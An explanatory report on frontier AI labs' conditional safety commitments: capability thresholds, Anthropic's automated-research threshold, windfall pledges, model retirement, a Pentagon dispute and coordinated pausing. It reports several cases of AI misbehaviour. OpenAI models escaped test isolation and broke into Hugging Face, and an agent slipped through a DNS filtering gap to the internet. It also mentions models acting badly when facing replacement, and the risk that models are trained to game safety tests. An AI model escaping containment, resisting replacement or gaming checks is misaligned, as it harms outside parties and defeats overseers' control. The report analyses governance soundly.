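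| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment | Recommended security levels; a safety case for other safeguards | Release waits for approval of the safety case; no fixed promise to halt development |
| Meta (February 2025) | A model that significantly helps with, or uniquely enables, a catastrophic attack | In outline | No release at the lower level until Meta reduces the risk; development stops at the higher one |
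| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on named tests | Numerical limits for release, with less detail on what follows | No general promise |

Meta's promise to stop development looks the firmest, but it applies only if the model "uniquely" enables an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the setting where it plans to use the model. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta could argue that its own does not "uniquely" enable the attack.

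xAI set the most visible limits. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Outsiders could check a number like this if they had the test. But it measures how often the model refuses, and a thief who trained the refusals away would be left with whatever dangerous knowledge the model has. A limit on refusals therefore can't replace a capability threshold.

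Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from fixed requirements. Its earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a specific list of controls. It still maintains the ASL-3 protections it activated in 2025 against chemical and biological misuse, but it found such lists "overly rigid" for more capable future models. For those, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. In October 2024, it had already replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

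Both changes make the policy more flexible, but they also make it harder to hold Anthropic to its terms. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

### A threshold that Anthropic kept rewriting

Triggers can be hard to define, as with automated AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner than a lab expects. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024. In the same revision, it stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them.

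In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research capability into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

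On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because a lab that can't tell whether a trigger has occurred can still take the required action if it isn't too burdensome.

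Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with one, which would be reached if AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified AI progress. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition of this threshold in its changelog.

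The policy illustrates the difference with figures. If developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. A lab that doubles its rate of progress makes those two years of progress in one, so its effective compute grows roughly 81-fold in a year.

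Faster research alone would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to produce this result. Suppose computing power still grows threefold in a year, but AI assistance lets researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in that time. Algorithms then improve 9-fold, and effective compute grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold. That is a year and a half of normal progress, since 9^1.5 = 27. For effective compute to grow 81-fold, which is two years of normal progress, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Doubling researchers' productivity might have even less effect than in this example, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

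Anthropic made the July revision, version 3.4, to clarify whether AI would meet the threshold by only keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. AI would have doubled the pace progress would otherwise have had, yet nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress, and a steady trend might stay steady. The company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

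Under the July text, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration, in which Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Much of the doubling must plausibly come from automated research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

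The final wording is much clearer than "two years in one", but AI could be doing most of a lab's research without meeting the threshold if something else slowed progress. Some risks of automated research, such as people losing track of what their AI systems are doing, don't depend on the overall pace of progress.

### METR's measurements

METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

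METR then made a much more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent eleven weeks examining benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies themselves, which makes an outside study like this valuable.

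METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

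Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, or its earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and mean that part of the acceleration isn't real.

METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

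A doubling in METR's data differs somewhat from the doubling in Anthropic's policy. METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. METR's baseline was nineteen or twenty months, but Anthropic must also compare its progress with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI. The results make it plausible that the company had reached the threshold, but they don't settle the question.

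Outsiders can't easily settle it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could accelerate other AI developers. This may well be true, since a description of how a lab doubled its speed would be useful to its rivals. Evidence for this trigger is therefore especially hard to publish.

### The November declaration

Anthropic had reported a smaller acceleration in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said leading indicators showed progress speeding up by "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

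METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so a lab in this position can defend saying either that its models have crossed the threshold or that they have not.

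Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator show its position changing within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

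In a report dated the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

The words "observe or expect" made the declaration possible, and they have the clear advantage of letting a lab act early. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it, so a lab that waited for them could discover that it needed safeguards months after it should have had them. Acting on expectations works like the buffer in Karnofsky's example.

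The disadvantage is that outsiders have much less to check. METR could at least examine data on past progress, but the public can't see Anthropic's forecasts. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models it means, how much acceleration the company expects, and when. In this case Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met, which is reassuring, but the same wording would have let it wait by deciding that it didn't yet expect a doubling.

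### What Anthropic had promised to do

By the time of the declaration, Anthropic no longer had to stop work until its safeguards were adequate, because it had dropped its earlier pledge to pause in February. The July version of the policy was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. In that version, Anthropic lists five things it will do at this threshold:

- complete "moonshot" research projects to find much stronger security against the best-resourced attackers
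- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- assess its models systematically for misaligned behaviour, partly by examining their inner workings, and test whether its methods can detect it
- find ways around its own safeguards better than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting such flaws
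- publish Risk Reports on all of this work, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, well before November. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed its goal for finding flaws in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bug bounties held between April and September. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it doesn't show that the company can find flaws equally well elsewhere.

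The list has no deadlines tied to the declaration and doesn't require Anthropic to finish the items on it before training the next model. Anthropic asks much more in its recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should have a strong argument that even state-backed attackers couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone, but it promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next one after August was due by February 2027.

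Two other promises apply when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic must also delay development as needed in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

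The November declaration does not clearly meet this definition. Anthropic declared that its expected rate of progress had met the threshold, but had just said that its newest released model had not. A reader could conclude that the company had no highly capable model yet, and that the rule on outside review did not apply. The promise to delay while in the lead is broader, because it also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". According to Zinner, Anthropic said in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow.

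## In what other situations have labs said in advance what they will do?

Safety frameworks mostly cover capability thresholds, but labs have also said what they will do if a model breaks out of its test environment, if the company becomes enormously profitable, if a government asks for a use that the lab has ruled out, and when they retire old models.

### A model breaks its limits

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced so that the tests would show what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

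OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided which workloads could restart, one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

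OpenAI had promised some of this beforehand. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed this. OpenAI therefore began tightening its safeguards on preliminary evidence, earlier than a strict reading of the framework required.

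But a threshold for hacking ability doesn't specify what a lab should do after a break-in, which a weaker model might also manage if defenses were weak. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to show how it complies with Californian and European law, does cover loss of control and incident response, but the August announcement doesn't mention it. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. It seems that OpenAI already had a reason to demand stronger safeguards but improvised the pauses.

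An incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's 30-minute rule for clearing top-priority alarms, which was part of the August announcement. An AI agent doing a search task in training was meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring caught the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the alarm was top priority, as an escape to the internet surely should be, that was five times as long as the rule allowed.

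OpenAI then went much further than the rule required. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its incident report, which says the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided to pause" all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Stopping the one run was existing practice, carried out late, but the wider pause was a new decision. OpenAI said in advance that the pause would end after proof that the gap was closed and further red-teaming. It judged for itself when it had met those conditions, and resumed on 1 October.

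The incident report also shows how a safety case can supply a trigger for stopping. OpenAI's case assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitors would notice if it found one. The first assumption was wrong. The monitors noticed when the model found a route, but the shutdown mechanism, which neither assumption covered, then failed. A lab that writes down the assumptions behind its approval can also promise to stop whenever one proves wrong, without having to foresee the particular accident.

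OpenAI came close to such a rule on 28 September, when it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on the framework that would codify this, so the rule may not have existed when training restarted three days later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline training environments and the AI agents OpenAI set to attack them. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

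OpenAI published more systematic rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. The output of frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

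The last provision directly addresses OpenAI's problem in September, because a broken safeguard should now stop the model instead of leaving it running. The 35-second figure is less informative than it looks, because the count starts when someone or something gives the order, and the September problem arose between the alarm and the halt.

Like the 30-minute rule, most of these are current practices, not promises. OpenAI also runs the reviews itself, although outsiders test its most capable models before release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models until they could meet its safety standards, which suggests that the reviews matter. On the day the rules came out, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over OpenAI's agents escaping from testing environments at least 80 times. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, which would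 leave the company less free to revise them.

OpenAI paused twice, at considerable expense, when nothing it had published clearly required pauses that broad. This suggests that a lab will sometimes stop without a binding promise. But the first incident had a victim outside the company, who could have made it public anyway. A harder test would be whether a lab pauses after an escape that nobody outside it could notice.

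### A lab earns extraordinary profits

A company that automated much of the world's work could make larger profits than any company in history. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies sign a binding agreement, long in advance, to donate part of any such profits for the benefit of humanity.

The trigger for the donation is the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Using a share adjusts for inflation and growth, and measures the company's size relative to the world economy. The donation works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The table uses illustrative rates and assumes a gross world product of $100 trillion and a company profit of $2 trillion.

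| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Donation rate | Profit in the slice | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company donates $209 billion, or about 10.5 percent of its profit. If *W* is gross world product and *s* is the company's profit as a share of it, the donation for any *s* between 1 and 10 percent is *W* × [0.01 × 0.009 + 0.20 × (*s* − 0.01)]. A company that earned $130 billion would owe only $300 million.

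The low rates at the bottom keep the clause from handicapping a company before it has made large profits. They also keep the expected cost of signing low. If a company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of earning $2 trillion in some year, and so owing $209 billion, its expected donation for that year is $209 million. It gains goodwill from the day it signs, but it will feel very differently once it owes the $209 billion. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, and it is why the proposal calls for a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law would probably let directors sign one, since courts give them wide latitude over donations.

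Accountants can check whether this trigger has been met more easily than anyone can judge whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. However, profit is a poor measure of a company's power if the company spends everything it earns on computing. A lab could dominate the economy while reporting losses, or move its profits into a subsidiary that hadn't signed the commitment. A company that owed the largest donations might also be powerful enough to resist attempts to collect them.

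No frontier lab appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause, but OpenAI made a similar commitment before the clause was proposed. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit.

OpenAI dropped the caps in its restructuring of October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Like the caps, the warrant takes effect only if the company is extraordinarily successful, but it gives the foundation a larger stake and doesn't limit the other shareholders' gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. This is a personal pledge and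 doesn't bind the company or its other shareholders.

### A lab retires a model

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it, to keep the results with the weights, and to record any preferences the model expresses about the development and use of future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

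Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. In tests, some of its models behaved badly when they faced replacement, and they might be safer if retirement were less final. Some users grow attached to a particular model, and researchers want to study old ones. Anthropic also thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though it is very uncertain about this. Keeping the weights costs little, and deletion could not be undone if Anthropic later changed its mind.

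The trigger is unusually clear for public models, because Anthropic announces each retirement. For internal models, only Anthropic knows which ones exist and whether it has used them significantly. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. There it repeated the promise but added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights.

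It may also need the exception to avoid a conflict with another promise. In Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment, a lab that cannot secure a dangerous model must not even store it. If a lab had promised both this and to keep its old models, it would have to break one promise if it could not protect a dangerous old model from thieves.

Anthropic has carried out the interviews. It tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who valued a particular model. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic went beyond its promise by keeping the model available to paying users and giving it a blog, but said it was not committing to do the same for other models. Outsiders can tell that Opus 3's weights still exist because people can use the model,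 but they have to take Anthropic's word for the rest.

OpenAI made a vaguer promise about retiring GPT-4o. After users protested against the model's removal from ChatGPT in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought it back and promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice. Altman hadn't said how long the notice would be, so users who felt cheated could not show that the company had broken its promise.

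### A government wants a use the lab has ruled out

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", wording that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from the later court opinion. These limits were in contracts, so unlike most lab commitments they created legal duties, but the duties fell on the customer, which wanted them removed.

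In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls it), told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, but objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable to control them. The limit on weapons, unlike the one on surveillance, could therefore lapse as models improve.

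In response, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk" in the department's systems. Bot Mutiny reports that the department's chief information officer then gave staff at most 180 days to remove it. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

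Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

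The judges disagreed about whether a company that openly refuses some uses is a danger to its customer. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. Lin had found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

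The majority's concern about sudden refusals is serious, because an army has good reason to want equipment that works when it is needed. But the department could have met that concern by ending the contract and buying from someone else. A designation that also covers contractors' defence work does far more damage to the company that refused, and other companies will notice. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the decision stands, a lab may find it safer not to write down its limits at all.

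On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

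This is the most expensive test so far of any commitment described in this section, and Anthropic kept its word. It withdrew its pledge to pause development in the same week, so unusually strong principles can't fully explain why it kept this one. The two commitments had different triggers. Hegseth made a definite demand with a deadline, which Amodei could only accept or refuse, and anyone could see which he did. Judging whether a lab has reached a capability threshold requires interpreting evaluations, and a lab that is getting close can usually find an honest reason to say that it isn't there yet.

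### Situations without a public commitment

No major lab appears to have said publicly that it would withdraw a model already in use if it found strong evidence that the model was deceiving it. Several have promised or adopted closely related measures. Anthropic says it will look systematically for misaligned behaviour once its models reach the automated-research threshold, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes capability levels for misalignment, and OpenAI has published guidelines on investigating misalignment incidents. These measures cover how a lab would look for deception or what it would do before release, but not what it would do with a model that millions of people are already using.

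That decision would be hard to make well under pressure. Withdrawing the model would disrupt customers and cost a lot of money, and the evidence would rarely be conclusive, so the lab's managers would have strong reasons to ask for one more test. A lab could decide beforehand what would count as strong evidence, such as repeated cases in which a model's internal activity contradicts its account of what it has done. It could also say who would judge the evidence, and how long the model could stay in service while they did.

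Labs also seem to have said little about what they would do if they failed or were sold. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models for the lifetime of the company, but a bankrupt lab's creditors, or a buyer, might acquire the weights without wanting the safety framework. The promises about open models described earlier cover the decision to release, but no major lab appears to have said what it would do if someone found a catastrophic ability in a model whose weights it had already published. The lab could not recall the copies, but it could promise to warn governments and help pay for defences.

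## Can a lab promise to hold back if its rivals do?

A lab that holds back alone may let a competitor take the lead, as in the payoff model earlier. Some labs have therefore made their commitments depend on what their rivals do. Some of these clauses let a lab relax its safeguards if others release equally dangerous models without them, and others require it to hold back if its rivals do.

### Escape clauses

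OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguard requirements for a High or Critical ability if another developer releases a model with that ability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

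Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is much looser. The company writes that some safeguards do society little good unless every lab with similarly capable models adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what the others do. It doesn't specify how far the others must fall short to affect its decision.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless developer's limits how far it can lower them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4, but not to 3 or below. Without such a limit, two labs with escape clauses could each cite the other's latest cut to justify its own next cut.

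The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, every lab can truthfully say that its own adds only a little danger. But if five labs each add 5 percent to the existing risk, together they add about 25 percent. Secrecy also makes a rival's safeguards hard to confirm.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known promise to a rival is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. It says that if a responsible project gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. If the second-placed lab drops out and helps the leader, the leader no longer has to hurry.

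OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. The rival has to get there before OpenAI does, so in a close race OpenAI can easily decline by saying that it is just as close. It would have more trouble arguing that no rival is safety-conscious, since Altman publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026 that labs should slow down. But slowing down alongside a competitor is a much smaller step than giving up the race to work for one. OpenAI also now has outside shareholders who would lose a lot of money if it did that, and competition law might not allow such a deal between two of the largest labs.

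### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic lists its obligations in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the policy's automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
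| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

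In December 2026 the leading labs are close together. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This makes it hard to meet the conditions for the scenario in which Anthropic leads, even if its November declaration about automated research means that it will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and other labs will not soon have one, such as internal figures on how much of their research AI does. Amodei has said the opposite, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was starting to build the next generation of AI "across the industry".

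Much also depends on the word "soon", which the policy doesn't define. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead. The obligation can apply if "soon" means within three months, but not if it means within six. Suppose it does apply, and Anthropic considers a lead significant if it is at least two months. If Anthropic stops work and its rivals carry on, after two months its lead will have shrunk to two months, and shortly afterwards it will be free to resume. If the safeguards take six months to build, the promise covers only about a third of that time.

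To conclude that it is in the scenario where competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic would need good evidence about every relevant competitor, because a single careless lab is enough to release it from the obligation. The evidence could include published safety cases, outside reviews and independent security tests. If Anthropic were 80 percent confident about each of four competitors, and the judgments were independent, it could be only 41 percent confident about all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). To be 90 percent confident about all four, it would need to be more than 97 percent confident about each.

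The evidence in December 2026 falls well short of this. In September OpenAI still described safety cases for its training as an aspiration, so it probably can't yet make the kind of argument that Anthropic's policy calls for. Chinese developers may count as well, since Amodei says the American lead over China is usually no more than six to twelve months.

General upleveling requires much less evidence, because it concerns one safeguard at one competitor and doesn't depend on anyone having a highly capable model. OpenAI's Control Room, a system for halting models, is a possible example. Anthropic would need to know how the system works, whether it has worked in tests, and what it would cost to copy. If it were much better than Anthropic's system and no more expensive to build, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it.

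So the only scenario likely to bind Anthropic at present doesn't require it to delay. Neither of the other two requires a delay if a close competitor has a highly capable model with poor safeguards, although this may be the most dangerous situation of all. Anthropic defends this by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is only a statement of intent.

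Better information about rivals would make these promises stronger without any change in their wording. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The figures on research and computing power would help show who is ahead, and those on oversight would help show whether a competitor's precautions count as strong.

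### Pausing together

A 2023 proposal takes a different approach. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever any of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. The trigger is a danger in one lab's model, so nobody has to judge who is ahead or how responsible the others are. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
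2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also holds back similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and puts safeguards in place, possibly with outside help.
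5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds, which could be stricter than the test that caused the pause.

If every lab pauses, none loses ground to the others. In a survey of 51 experts that the two researchers cite, 93 percent thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is difficult to get all the labs to do it. The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the labs pause.

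| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Alaga and Schuett's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | The least desirable, but the easiest to start with |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together | Better, but labs may refuse to sign |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with one auditor that tests every lab's models | The auditor | Close to the best balance of benefit and feasibility |
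| Required pausing | A law, enforced by a regulator | The regulator | The eventual goal, but slow to achieve |

Alaga and Schuett point out that courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a lab could break the contract and pay the penalty. They suggest tying penalties to revenue to make this prohibitively expensive. Cloud companies could also agree to cut off a lab's computing during a pause.

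Every version of such a promise is hard to verify. A lab might submit one model for testing and release another. The GPT-4 model that outside testers examined before its release in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI deployed. An auditor could give the tested and deployed models the same secret questions and compare their answers. Or it could compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested weights and ask the company running the model to check that the deployed weights match. But labs often update models after release, so a match on the first day proves little about the model people are using three months later.

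Labs could also train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this, as do long tests where people keep changing their questions.

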